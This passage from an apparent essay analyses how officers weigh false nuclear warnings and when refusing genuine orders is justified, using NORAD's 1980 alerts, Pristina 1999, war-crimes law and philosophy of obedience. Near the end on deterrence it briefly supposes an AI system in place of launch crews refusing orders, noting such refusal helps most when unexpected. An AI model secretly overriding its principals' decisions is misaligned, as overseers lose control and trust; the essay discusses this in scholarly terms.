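- The numbers did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce.
- Different command posts were receiving different numbers.

Each of these observations is much more likely with a broken machine than with an attack. The lack of warnings from the sensors was probably the strongest evidence, because the chip could not have caused it. In the Department of Defense memo *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the missing sensor data had made the duty officers aware "from the beginning that the situation was probably a false alarm".

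Even so, the incident lasted 33 minutes. Twenty-four minutes after the first false missiles appeared, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which brings in commanders as senior as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. In response, Pacific Command launched its airborne command post. Hart and Goldwater say the conference was called to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation far too generous, since NORAD had already assessed the information as false about nine minutes before the conference was called. He suspects the officers were following their checklists, which did not cover a display they did not trust and could not explain.

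Three days later NORAD set its computers up as they had been on 3 June, hoping to reproduce the fault, and the false missiles appeared again. A software fix meant to catch them failed. After three and a half minutes NORAD formally reported that there was no attack, but the bomber crews had already started their engines again, and Strategic Air Command stayed on alert for 17 minutes. Podvig's criticism is hard to answer here, because by then everybody knew that the system was producing false warnings.

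Afterwards, NORAD changed the test messages so they no longer looked like attack warnings, and added a display of what it was sending to the other command posts. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to check NORAD's data against the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

The chip's errors were so strange that they made the officers' task easier. Seven months earlier, in November 1979, somebody had accidentally fed a simulated attack into NORAD's live system. A simulation is meant to look like a real attack, so the officers could not have recognized it by an odd pattern. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was about to telephone Carter when he learned that the warning was false.

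### How often alarms are false

For a few years of the Cold War, NORAD's records show how common false warnings were. When a sensor picked up something that might be a missile, the command posts held a short conference to evaluate it. Most of these were routine. Marsh obtained the number of conferences that dealt with a possible threat to North America:

| Year | Possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
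|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 255 | 0 |

Of the 999 possible threats over seven years, six reached a threat assessment conference and none was an attack. Marsh attributes the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests, and new rules about when to hold a conference, so it does not necessarily mean that the equipment got worse.

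Hart and Goldwater attribute two of the four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980 to the simulated attack and the chip, and the other two to real objects. In October 1979 a radar mistook part of an old rocket, about to fall out of orbit, for a missile. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles from a submarine in a training exercise, and the path of one seemed to threaten the United States. The sensors had detected that launch correctly, and the officers had to work out its purpose.

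*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, lists a fifth conference on 6 June 1980. Podvig thinks this is a mistake, and a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), supports him by describing the incident as contained below the level of a conference. GAO's testimony four years later, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, reported that NORAD had dealt with the causes of the earlier failures but that false warnings had not stopped.

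An officer who knew only that the next alarm was a "possible threat" would have good reason to think it false. If all n earlier cases were harmless, one standard formula puts the chance that the next is a real attack at 1 in n + 2, or about 1 in 1,000 after 999 cases. The formula is crude, and it gives the same odds for a flicker on one sensor as for a mass attack shown on several, but it indicates roughly how much evidence an alarm must provide before anyone should believe it.

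*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites scholars who think that AI could make early warning faster and more accurate. A machine can apply Bayes' rule more quickly than a frightened officer, but it cannot learn from the same record what a real nuclear attack looks like on these sensors, because the record contains no examples. A program that called every alarm false would have been right every time from 1977 to 1983, but it would have been useless in a real attack. The machine's designers would have to supply the missing probabilities from simulations or their own judgement.

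Podvig worries about what would have happened if the officers of June 1980 had been looking at an AI's assessment instead of a row of numbers. They could have called NORAD, but the people there might not have known how the AI reached its conclusion either. Direct access to the sensors would still have helped the officers, provided they were willing to trust the sensors over a more sophisticated display.

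### The action threshold

Suppose an officer's best estimate of the probability of an attack is p. He must either confirm the warning or decline to. Let F be how much worse it is to confirm a false alarm than not to, and M how much worse it is to miss a real attack than to confirm it.

If he confirms, he is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If he declines, he is wrong with probability p, and the expected cost is pM. He should confirm only if

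(1 − p)F < pM

which rearranges to

p > F/(F + M)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. It is 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 0.9 if a false confirmation is nine times as bad as a missed attack. At a probability of 50%, an officer with a threshold of 0.9 should not confirm, because with M set to 1, the expected harm is 4.5 from confirming and 0.5 from declining.

The threshold can also be stated as the strength of evidence the officer needs. If the odds start at 1 to 1,000 and have to reach 9 to 1, the likelihood ratio must be more than 9,000. The five-missile alarm supplied a ratio of only 1,000. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* proposes a test of this kind for attack warning and notes that it requires a starting probability. In a crisis with starting odds of 1 to 100, a ratio above 900 would be enough, so the officer should confirm the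 same alarm that he should have rejected in calmer times. Barrett and colleagues build a similar change into their model, assuming that leaders want evidence from both satellites and radars in normal times but may accept either one in a crisis.

Some actions require a higher probability of attack than others. Starting a bomber's engines wastes fuel and frightens the crew, but it is easy to undo. Leaving the bombers on the ground during an attack could mean losing them. If losing them is 99 times as bad as starting the engines needlessly, starting them is justified once the probability of an attack exceeds 1%. Strategic Air Command could therefore reasonably send its crews to their aircraft on 3 June 1980 on a warning that nobody would have taken to the president. The same reasoning does not justify repeating the alert on 6 June, when the probability of an attack was probably far below 1%.

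Machines have thresholds too, whether or not their designers think of them as value judgements. Hart and Goldwater note that the satellites had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch without sending the officers too many irrelevant signals. Marsh observes that reducing one kind of error increases the other. Better sensors can reduce both, but someone still has to set each sensor's threshold, and the choice depends on which error that person would rather risk.

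Some statisticians have tried to avoid using starting odds that nobody can justify. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, describes Abraham Wald's proposal to choose the rule whose worst result is the least bad. In the example, with M as 1 and F as 9, never confirming has an expected harm of 1 if there is an attack. Confirming every five-missile alarm has an expected harm of 0.9 if there is an attack, since only a tenth of attacks would appear as five missiles, and about 0.001 on a night without one. Wald's method selects the second policy because its worst case is slightly better. At starting odds of 1 to 1,000, however, that policy's false confirmations would do far more harm than its correct ones would prevent.

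Jeffrey calls this method "an unprofitable extreme of caution" for general use, and he doubts that Nature chooses the worst possible odds to hurt us, though an enemy might. Podvig sees the same thinking in the American procedures of 1980, which were based on the assumption that the Soviet Union could attack at any minute. Planners who ignore how unlikely an attack is can easily make an accidental war more likely.

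### Where doubt becomes refusal

M is the loss that results if the officer does not confirm a real attack. It could be very large if confirmation would have let people take shelter. But if confirmation would only have let his country destroy foreign cities in return, the officer might think little or nothing of value was lost.

As M falls, the threshold rises. It is 0.9 when M is a ninth of F and 0.99 when M is a 99th of F, and the likelihood ratio needed in the example rises from 9,000 to 99,000. The five-missile alarm and a radar detection together give a ratio of 95,000. An officer with a threshold of 0.9 would confirm the warning as soon as the radars detected missiles, but that evidence would fall just short for an officer with a threshold of 0.99, who would hold back.

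When M reaches zero, the threshold is 1. The officer would then need certainty, which no sensor can provide, and even certainty would give him no reason to confirm. If he thinks retaliation would be worse than doing nothing, M is negative and no probability is high enough. He could report after every alarm that the evidence was insufficient, which would be true by his own standard. But more evidence would never change his answer, because he has refused the policy of retaliation and is expressing his refusal as doubt.

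The counterfactual test identifies this officer correctly. He would still hold back if he believed the warning, whereas the officer with a threshold of 0.9 would confirm. The test works less well for thresholds very close to 1. An officer who required a probability of 99.9999% would confirm if he were certain, so by this test his restraint is epistemic. But no satellite or radar could satisfy him, and a commander would get the same result from him as from a man who refused outright. It helps to ask him also what evidence would be enough. If he cannot name any that the sensors could supply, he is refusing in practice.

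The officer acts on behalf of the country's leaders, who may weigh F and M differently than he does. Suppose they would set the threshold at 50% and he privately uses 90%. If the probability that the warning is real is 40% or 95%, both thresholds lead to the same decision. At 70%, he declines to confirm a warning that they would want confirmed, because he disagrees with them about what matters. He does doubt the warning, but he would have confirmed it despite that doubt if he had shared their values.

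### Who should decide what is certain enough

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that scientists face this problem whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so somebody has to decide when the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought this depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure that a drug did not contain a lethal amount of poison, but less sure that a batch of belt buckles was free of defects. He wondered how confident Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves this.

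On this view, an officer who declares an alarm false makes an ethical judgement as well as a factual one, whether he notices it or not. Rudner thought it was worse not to notice, because scientists who made such judgements unconsciously or haphazardly left part of their method uncontrolled.

Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires value judgments, and concluded that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor deciding whether to vaccinate children needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a vet deciding whether to vaccinate pet monkeys. A single verdict of safe or unsafe may be wrong for one of them, but if the scientist reports the probability that the batch is safe, each can apply a suitable threshold.

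Nuclear warning fits Jeffrey's example well, because the same report goes to people who must make different decisions. The commander of the bombers must decide whether to start their engines, and the president may have to decide whether to start a war, so a plain "true" or "false" is not enough for both. Hart and Goldwater reached a similar conclusion about the organisation, recommending that responsibility for judging whether the country was under attack stay separate from responsibility for responding. NORAD also graded its reports by confidence. Under a new rule described in *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD briefing paper from July 1980, Strategic Air Command would not prepare its forces until NORAD reported medium or high confidence, or until direct sensor data arrived.

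Rudner had anticipated the proposal that scientists should report only probabilities. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and that accepting it also requires values. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses of this kind either, but he admitted that the objection was among the most serious difficulties for his view.

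In practice, an officer's probability estimate depends on starting odds that experts cannot agree on. He also has to stop checking at some point and report, and how long he checks depends partly on what he fears. These choices still usually distort a stated probability less than a verdict of true or false. He can give a range or mention that he has not heard from the radars, and his superiors can take that into account.

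In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Part of her case concerns the form in which advisers must communicate, and it applies to NORAD's grades, which reduce the number of value judgements hidden in a report but do not eliminate them. If an officer can report only low, medium or high confidence, somebody must decide where medium begins, and under the rule of July 1980 that decision also determined when the bombers would prepare to leave.

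If an officer thinks the odds are even but reports "false", his superiors will probably take him to mean that an attack is very unlikely. The evidence doesn't support that claim. He reports "false" because he thinks confirming a false alarm would be worse than missing an attack. Jeffrey would have him report "50%" and let the leaders apply their own values.

The leaders may also know things the officer does not. Suppose a general has intelligence about a growing crisis and would have started with odds of an attack of 1 to 100. The five-missile alarm should raise his estimate to 91%. If the officer reports only "false", the general may never make that calculation. Even a report of "50%" would not be enough, because the general could not tell how much of the figure came from the alarm and how much from the officer's more relaxed view of the Americans. The officer ought to report separately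 what the computer showed, what the operators saw on the satellite picture, and which sensors could not yet have seen anything.

An officer who thinks the chance of a nuclear attack is even might reasonably fear that reporting "50%" would have the same effect as reporting "confirmed", because few leaders could hear that number and calmly wait for more information. He might also not be allowed to report a probability. If Lebedev is right that Petrov's directive allowed him only to confirm an alarm or declare it false, then "false" may have been the only way to say "not confirmed". In that case the fault was in the form of the report, and his superiors could have corrected for it if they knew what threshold he was using.

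But if he had the choice and said "false" to prevent his superiors from reacting, he was making their decision for them and hiding it. The National Academies warn that pressure to reduce uncertainty can lead to "catastrophic misinformation". The officer's report would also have been misinformation, and it could have been catastrophic for his own side if a real attack was on the way.

Epistemic restraint therefore still differs from normative refusal, and the difference is whether better evidence would change the decision. Values are involved in both, because every officer who acts under uncertainty needs a threshold for confirming a warning, and values set that threshold. Restraint at even odds is epistemic as long as the officer would confirm a warning he was sure of. At exactly 50%, declining to confirm requires only the belief that a false confirmation is somewhat worse than a missed attack.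 Petrov did not have to think that a missed attack would be harmless or that retaliation was wrong, so a pacifist and a committed nuclear officer could both have given his answer.

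## Refusing an order known to be genuine

On 13 June 1999 General Wesley Clark, the American commander of NATO's forces in Europe, flew to Macedonia and ordered Lieutenant General Mike Jackson in person to block the runway at Pristina airfield, which Russian troops had occupied the day before. Jackson, the British commander of the peacekeeping force then entering Kosovo, knew who was giving the order and what was at the airfield, and he did not block the runway. Forces News' obituary *Former British Army chief General Sir Mike Jackson dies aged 80* reports that he "supposedly" told Clark, "I'm not going to start World War Three for you".

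Jackson is the natural counterpart to Petrov, who doubted a warning and had received no order, because Jackson had an order that he could not doubt. His case is less simple than his famous remark suggests.

### The runway at Pristina

NATO had just ended an 11-week bombing campaign against Yugoslavia over its treatment of the Albanians in Kosovo. Russian peacekeepers were due to serve alongside NATO's, but Russia wanted its own sector and NATO refused. On 11 June about 250 Russian soldiers left their peacekeeping posts in Bosnia and drove towards Pristina. Clark expected them to hold the airfield until reinforcements landed and then to demand the north of Kosovo, which would have split the province.

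Clark gave two orders, which later accounts often treat as one. The first was to land paratroopers by helicopter before the Russians arrived. In *General Wesley Clark*, an interview for the American television series Frontline, Clark says he first telephoned Javier Solana, NATO's secretary general, to check that he had the authority, and that Solana replied, "Of course you have the authority." Clark also warned Washington. The French government pulled its battalion out, the British paratroopers waited beside their helicopters for most of the afternoon, and the operation did not go ahead. The second order, once the Russians were there, was to block the runway so that no more could land.

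Clark and Jackson agreed that a small Russian force held the airfield. Clark heard at Jackson's headquarters that no more Russian troops could reach it by air, but he did not accept this. The two men also disagreed about what blocking the runway would lead to and whether it was worth the risk. Bisenic, in *FEUILLETON 25 years of NATO bombing of Serbia (41)*, quotes Clark as believing that the Russians were too weak to fight NATO directly, though he did not deny there was a risk. Jackson thought the airfield mattered little and saw no sense in antagonising a country whose help had been vital in getting a peace agreement. Brigadier Adrian Freer, who spent that first night at the airfield with the Russians, took Jackson's side 25 years later in Prishtina Insight's *British Brigadier Recalls ‘World War Three’ Moment in Kosovo*. He said the Russians were few but well armed, and that a shooting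 war "could have escalated very easily".

According to Bisenic, Clark told Jackson to obey or hand over his command. Jackson left the room, came back a few minutes later with a smile, and said the British government had forbidden him to carry out the order. Jackson had suggested using British armoured vehicles instead of helicopters, knowing that London would almost certainly veto it. London then allowed a British brigade to isolate the airfield but not to block the runway.

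The United States instead dealt with the reinforcements by asking nearby countries to keep Russian aircraft out of their airspace. The Irish Times' *Jackson tries to put brave face on loss of Kosovo airport* reported at the time that Hungary and Bulgaria had refused permission, and Romania did too. The Russians at the airfield ran out of food and water and asked to share the airfield. They stayed until July 2003, and nobody fired a shot. The outcome is consistent with Jackson's judgement, but it does not prove that Clark misjudged the Russians, because nobody found out what they would have done if British tanks had driven onto the runway.

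### How far Jackson refused

Newsweek broke the story that summer. The Irish Times' *`Clash of the generals' hints at US, British tensions* reported that the magazine claimed Jackson "blankly refused", while Downing Street admitted only to "discussions". But Fox (1999), in *Gen. Strangelove and the Wimps*, writes that Jackson "did not exactly refuse the order". Fox also places the remark about a world war in a teleconference on 11 June, two days before the meeting in Macedonia, so the date of the remark is uncertain too.

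Fox's explanation is NATO's "red card", which lets a national commander decline a NATO order that goes against his country's interests. Governments that lend troops to the alliance keep full command of them, and a NATO commander may direct them only in the mission their governments have approved. Fox thinks that moving against the Russians would have been a different mission, and in effect an invitation to go to war. By his count, governments used the red card at least three times during the move into Kosovo, and the Americans used it too. Jackson's immediate superior, the American admiral James Ellis, supported him and referred the matter to Washington, where General Hugh Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, agreed with his British counterpart not to back Clark's plan. Shelton later told the Senate that he found Jackson's actions "troubling", which Fox regards as hypocrisy. When Frontline's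 interviewer asked Clark about generals who disobey the supreme commander, Clark rejected that description and called it "a policy issue".

On this account, Clark's order was genuine but probably exceeded his authority. Jackson also answered to his own government, which could overrule Clark, and he had time to ask for its decision. Missile crews can't do the same, because they have no time to ask and nobody above the president to appeal to.

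Jackson probably still passes the counterfactual test. He knew that the order was genuine. He may have doubted that more Russians could arrive by air, but believing they could would hardly have changed his mind, because blocking the runway in front of approaching aircraft would have been at least as likely to start a fight. He might have gone ahead if he had been certain that the Russians would give way, but epistemic restraint means doubting the facts behind an order, not its consequences. If doubts about consequences counted, nearly every moral objection to an attack would count too, because it depends on some forecast of what the attack will do.

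It is harder to say whether Jackson thought the order was immoral or only unwise. Course material for senior officers at the US National Defense University treats illegal, unwise and immoral orders as separate problems. It describes the guidance on illegal orders as clear but leaves open how officers should respond to the other two, including whether to resign quietly or in protest. Jackson first objected on grounds of military judgement, but an order that risks war between nuclear powers over a runway is unwise enough to be immoral as well.

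Jackson did not advocate disobedience. He told The Independent years later that an officer must "get on with what you've been told to do, or resign", and he was ready to resign over the runway. A clearer refusal might have come from James Blunt, later a pop singer, who was then leading the first British column and, as a captain, could not have telephoned the government. He recalls in *How James Blunt saved us from World War 3* that the word "destroy" came over the radio while some 200 Russians pointed weapons at his men. His unit queried the instruction, and he says he would have refused it even if Jackson had not intervened. Jackson did intervene, so Blunt never had to refuse.

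Disobedience had also helped to create the crisis. The Russian general Leonid Ivashov, whom Bisenic quotes, says that the chief of the general staff ordered the column to turn back after it had crossed into Kosovo. Ivashov says he told its commander, Viktor Zavarzin, to keep going, because the president had decided on the move and the defence minister had ordered it, and advised him to switch off his mobile phone. Vladimir Putin, who was then secretary of the Security Council, says instead that the chief of the general staff proposed the operation himself. If Ivashov is right, Russian soldiers were facing NATO's tanks because an officer had disobeyed an order, and Jackson's disobedience then kept the tanks from moving against them. A general willingness to ignore orders would therefore have helped Zavarzin as much as Jackson.

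### Mistakes of fact and mistakes of law

Nobody suggests that blocking a runway is a war crime, but the law is clearer about orders to commit crimes. The charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried Nazi leaders, did not accept following orders as a defence, though it allowed judges to treat an order as a reason for a lighter sentence. Colangelo (2018), in *The Duty to Disobey Illegal Nuclear Strike Orders*, infers from this that subordinates have a duty to disobey any order they would commit a crime by obeying.

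The Rome Statute of 1998, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, is slightly kinder to subordinates. Under Article 33, an order excuses the person who carried it out only if that person

- had a legal obligation to obey,
- did not know that the order was unlawful, and
- received an order that was not manifestly unlawful.

All three conditions must hold. Under the article, every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity is manifestly unlawful, so in practice the excuse applies mainly to war crimes.

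Article 32 distinguishes mistakes of fact from mistakes of law, which is nearly the same as the distinction between doubting a report and refusing an order. A mistake of fact excuses a person if it removes the intent or knowledge that the crime requires. A gunner who shells a hospital because he believes it is a barracks did not intend to attack a hospital. A mistake about whether the law forbids the act is normally no excuse. A gunner who knows it is a hospital, but thinks he may shell it because the enemy shelled one first, is guilty. There are two narrow exceptions, which apply when the legal mistake removes the required intent or when Article 33 applies.

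A soldier ordered to destroy a bus makes a mistake of fact if he fires because headquarters has wrongly told him that the passengers are armed fighters. He makes a mistake of law if he knows they are prisoners but fires because he thinks the order makes it legal, and Article 33 then gives him no defense. Colangelo notes that the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* gives an order to kill people who have surrendered and are under control as an example of a clearly illegal order.

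Courts judge soldiers on the facts as the soldiers understood them, but expect everyone to know the basic prohibitions. That seems fair to the soldier, who often cannot check a report but can be taught not to shoot prisoners. It also means the duty to disobey gives very little protection against false warnings. If someone deceives a soldier about who is on a bus, an order to fire on it looks lawful to him and the duty never arises. Armies have a separate duty to cancel an attack when the facts turn out to be different, but they can do so only if somebody notices the error.

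### American and German soldiers

Countries differ on when a soldier may refuse an order. In the United States, soldiers must refuse "clearly illegal orders to commit violations of the law of war", according to a manual that Colangelo quotes. Under the *Manual for Courts-Martial*, they should assume that any other order is lawful, and they disobey it at their own risk. If a military judge later finds the order lawful, an honest belief that it was wrong is no defence, and the *Manual for Courts-Martial* expressly rules out conscience, religion and personal philosophy as excuses.

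Germany's Soldiers Act, a law of 1956 shaped by the experience of Nazism, gives soldiers more grounds for refusing orders. A German soldier must not obey an order that would involve committing any crime, not only a war crime. He may also ignore an order that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose. In 2005 the Federal Administrative Court went further in the case of Florian Pfaff, a major who had stopped work on a military software project because he thought that it might support the American invasion of Iraq. Pfaff knew that his orders were genuine and did not dispute what the software did. A lower court had demoted him, but the Federal Administrative Court cleared him, holding that the constitution protected his freedom of conscience even in uniform, whereas an American major in his position would probably have lost.

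The American rule has come under pressure since late 2025. After Democratic lawmakers reminded soldiers in a video that they could refuse illegal orders, Donald Trump called it "seditious behavior". AlterNet, citing CNN, reported that an Army brigadier general suggested that a commander who receives an illegal order should ask to retire. A commander who retires avoids carrying out the order but leaves it in place for a successor, so retiring protects the people under attack less than refusing would.

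In April 2026 Trump threatened to destroy "every bridge in Iran" and every power plant in the country. IBTimes UK's *Retired US General Says US Military Leaders Are Duty-Bound To Reject Illegal Orders From Trump* (2026) reports that more than 100 specialists in international law considered the threat a war crime. The general, Mark Hertling, wanted officers to push back until their superiors changed the order. Armies may lawfully attack a bridge that carries enemy supplies, so a pilot ordered to bomb one bridge might need to know a good deal about it before calling the order illegal. An order to destroy every bridge is much easier to recognize as illegal, because it ignores whether each one is a lawful target.

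### Illegal nuclear orders

Colangelo applies the same standard to nuclear weapons. He argues that if conventional weapons could achieve the same or a similar military aim near civilians, an order to use nuclear weapons instead would most likely be manifestly illegal, and a commander who obeyed it could be guilty of a war crime. He does not argue that every use of nuclear weapons is illegal. The International Court of Justice declined to say so in 1996, leaving open an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival is at stake, and some governments have argued that a small nuclear weapon could lawfully destroy warships on the high seas.

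His reason is that in such a case nuclear weapons add suffering but no military gain. Beyond the larger blast, he lists radiation that damages survivors' DNA and harms their children, the near impossibility of rescuing anyone at the scene, environmental damage that could cause famine, and psychological injury that lasts for generations. The laws of war forbid attacks that cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. If two weapons offer the same advantage, choosing the one that causes vastly more harm is very hard to defend.

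Colangelo relies on the legal scholar Mark Osiel for the principle that an order is not manifestly illegal if a soldier has to exercise situational judgement to recognise its illegality. But Colangelo's test requires a great deal of that judgement, because someone has to know the aim of the strike, how many civilians live nearby, and whether conventional weapons could achieve that aim in time. A launch crew cannot work out any of this from its order.

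Colangelo answers that only people with enough information to recognise an illegal order can be liable for obeying it, and he expects them to be near the top of the chain of command. His argument therefore still works for a few generals and their lawyers, who could refuse an order to use a nuclear weapon on a target next to a city when conventional bombers could destroy the target just as well. It works much less well for the crews, because the law would probably excuse them for obeying, which leaves them no clear legal duty to refuse. His thesis is also weakest after a nuclear attack, when conventional forces may no longer be able to achieve results similar to those of a nuclear weapon.

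### Why anyone should obey a mistaken order

The law requires soldiers to obey many orders they think are mistaken, and philosophers have tried to explain how that could be reasonable. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), Joseph Raz describes a soldier named Jeremy whose commander orders him to take and use a tradesman's van. A friend gives Jeremy good arguments against doing so. Jeremy does not deny that the friend may be right, but he replies that it is not for him to decide what is best and that he should obey an order even when it is wrong.

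Raz thinks that Jeremy has understood what an order is. We weigh ordinary reasons against one another, but an order is both a reason to act and a reason to disregard certain other reasons. If Jeremy merely weighed the order against his other reasons, he would obey only when he already agreed or nearly agreed, and his commander could not coordinate anything. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz adds a test for when someone deserves this deference. People must be likely to do better, judged by the reasons that already apply to them, if they follow the authority than if they decide for themselves. A general who sees the whole front will often pass that test with a soldier who sees one street.

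Raz sets limits on obedience, and Jeremy says that he would refuse to commit an atrocity. Raz also distinguishes clear mistakes from great ones, using the example of adding up a long list of numbers. If exactly one of thirty numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though perhaps only by a little. A total that is off by thousands may look plausible until someone adds the numbers again. People can reject an authority's clear mistakes without redoing its work, but they would have to do the reasoning that the authority was there to spare them in order to find the great ones.

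The rule on manifestly unlawful orders follows the same pattern. A soldier doesn't need to review the campaign to see that he must not shoot prisoners. But a nuclear launch ordered on bad evidence could be the greatest mistake anyone ever made without the crew clearly seeing that it was one. Jackson wasn't objecting to a clear mistake either. He weighed the airfield against the danger, as Clark had, and reached the opposite conclusion. On Raz's view, an order should prevent a subordinate from reweighing the reasons like this, unless the commander had no authority to give it. This is why the red card matters so much to Jackson's defence.

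Raz's account explains obedience to someone who knows better. In *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007), David Estlund argues that a soldier may have a duty to obey even when he is right about the war and his government is wrong. He compares the soldier to a jailer who believes that a prisoner is innocent. If the trial was fair, most people would not want the jailer to free the prisoner on his own judgement, even though the sentence is a mistake. Similarly, if an honest and reasonably reliable political process has considered whether a war is just, the soldier would be wrong to substitute his own judgement. Estlund's argument covers honest mistakes only within limits, and it does not justify obeying a government that lies about its reasons or orders a massacre.

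Jeff McMahan, the best-known critic of the idea that soldiers on both sides of a war are morally equal, rejects this kind of argument in *Killing in War* (2009). People who have done nothing to make themselves liable to attack keep their right not to be killed, and another country's institutions cannot take it away. The comparison with a trial also makes a government's decision to go to war look fairer than it is. A defendant has a lawyer, an impartial judge and usually an appeal, while the foreigners a war will kill have no part in the decision to fight it. At most one side in a war can be right about its justice, and sometimes neither is, so soldiers who simply trust their governments will be wrong at least half the time.

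Estlund could reply that he defends trust only in governments that meet certain conditions. But those conditions are demanding, and the American launch procedure falls far short of them. The president alone decides, within a few minutes, and has no duty to take anyone's advice. Voters chose the president and lawyers vetted the plans, so the process has some legitimacy, but nobody in it has time to consider properly whether this particular attack is right. McMahan has the stronger case about nuclear weapons, while Estlund's argument works better for slower decisions that a parliament has properly debated.

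### An order to retaliate after a real attack

In the hardest case, an officer who holds back has no reason to doubt the warning or the order. The satellites and radars agree, warheads have landed, the codes match, and the president has ordered the crews to destroy the enemy's cities.

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), Gregory Kavka illustrates what is strange about this position by imagining a country that can probably prevent a terrible attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate against innocent people. The intention has to be real because a bluff might leak. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions and achieve nothing.

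Intending to retaliate and actually retaliating can deserve different judgements, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that the chance of an attack is 10% if the country does not intend to retaliate and 1% if it does, that the attack would kill 50 million people, and that retaliation would kill 50 million more. Without the intention, the expected number of deaths is 10% of 50 million, or 5 million. With it, the number is 1% of 100 million, or 1 million. Forming the intention therefore saves 4 million lives on average. But once the attack has happened, retaliating would raise the number of deaths from 50 million to 100 million, which looks monstrous.

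Kavka concludes that it can be right to intend something that it would be wrong to do. Most moral traditions hold instead that if an act is wrong, a settled intention to commit it is wrong too. Kavka also concludes that a good and rational person could not form such an intention, because she would know that when the time came she would have no reason to carry it out. To form it and so protect her country, she would first have to make herself a worse person.

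Other philosophers have argued that making the threat and carrying it out must be judged alike. John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez argue in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987) that since killing the innocent is wrong, intending to kill them is also wrong, and countries must give up the threat even if that is dangerous. David Gauthier argued the opposite in 1984, claiming that if adopting the policy was rational, then so is carrying it out when it fails. His argument is hard to accept at the moment of launch, when the officer would be killing 50 million people to stay consistent with a plan that has already failed. The policy was worth having because it made an attack less likely, and that benefit is gone once the attack has happened.

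If retaliation would achieve nothing, the officer who refuses is right, and the refusal is purely normative. But the enemy might have missiles left that a counterattack could destroy, or might stop firing once it began to suffer. The legality of retaliation also depends on what it could achieve. Colangelo concedes that a commander might defend an illegal nuclear strike as a belligerent reprisal, an otherwise unlawful act that answers the enemy's own violation. But the accepted purpose of a reprisal is to make the enemy return to the law, so revenge on a country that has nothing left to fire would not qualify.

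A crew underground would know almost none of this, which is Raz's reason for leaving such questions to someone else and also why governments drill crews so thoroughly. In practice, nuclear states avoid Kavka's second paradox by dividing the roles: leaders make the threat, and crews learn to obey without reconsidering it. If an enemy learned that the crews, or an AI system in their place, would refuse, the threat would deter it less. Refusal therefore does the most good and the least harm when nobody expects it, and a government can hardly design for that openly.

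### Sparing a lawful target

The orders refused so far were illegal, reckless or pointless, but a soldier can also hold back from an attack that is lawful and militarily sensible. George Orwell did so in the Spanish Civil War, when a half-dressed enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed, but he also did not feel like shooting, because "a man who is holding up his trousers isn't a 'Fascist'". Michael Walzer collected this and similar stories in *Just and Unjust Wars*, and *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) starts from them.

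The laws of war permit soldiers to attack legitimate targets under certain conditions but never oblige them to, which, as Shany and Shereshevsky say, is uncontested. Orwell's man was a legitimate target, so Orwell could legally have killed him or let him go. They think this freedom helps to keep wars limited, because armies seldom use all the force the law allows.

They turn this into an argument against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human involvement. They accept, for the sake of argument, that such weapons might obey the law better than soldiers do. But a machine that attacks every lawful target whenever it can would still remove the valuable possibility that someone changes their mind at the last moment, which keeps the target's fate open until then. They care more about the choice itself than the soldier's motive, and would count sparing someone on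 a whim as well as out of compassion.

Kevin Jon Heller, whose criticism Shany and Shereshevsky cite, points out that soldiers who are free to spare people are also free to be cruel. Anyone who counts Orwell's restraint in favour of human soldiers has to count against them the civilians whom other soldiers murdered. Shany and Shereshevsky reply that their argument does not depend on compassion doing more good than anger does harm. This reply protects their argument from Heller's objection but makes it less persuasive. If autonomous weapons killed far fewer people, most people at risk would surely prefer a predictable machine to a soldier who might or might not feel merciful. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh their case, and that a machine built to hold back in some lawful cases would weaken it, though they see few signs that any state plans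 to build one.

A soldier can show this kind of restraint without claiming that the attack would be a crime, and he breaks none of the laws of war by letting the target go. He passes the counterfactual test easily, since he can see exactly who is in front of him. But Orwell had no order to shoot that particular man. If an officer had told him to fire, the laws of war would still not have obliged him to, but his own army's discipline probably would have. The freedom that Shany and Shereshevsky value belongs to the whole chain of command, and a commander can exercise it first by ordering the attack. Sparing a lawful target against a direct order is usually legal under international law but an offence under domestic law.

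### The Berlin border guards

Hans-Hermann Hertle, Mary Elise Sarotte and other historians who have reconstructed the night of 9 November 1989 found no order for East German border guards to shoot. Their findings contradict the popular story that the Berlin Wall fell that night because the guards refused such orders.

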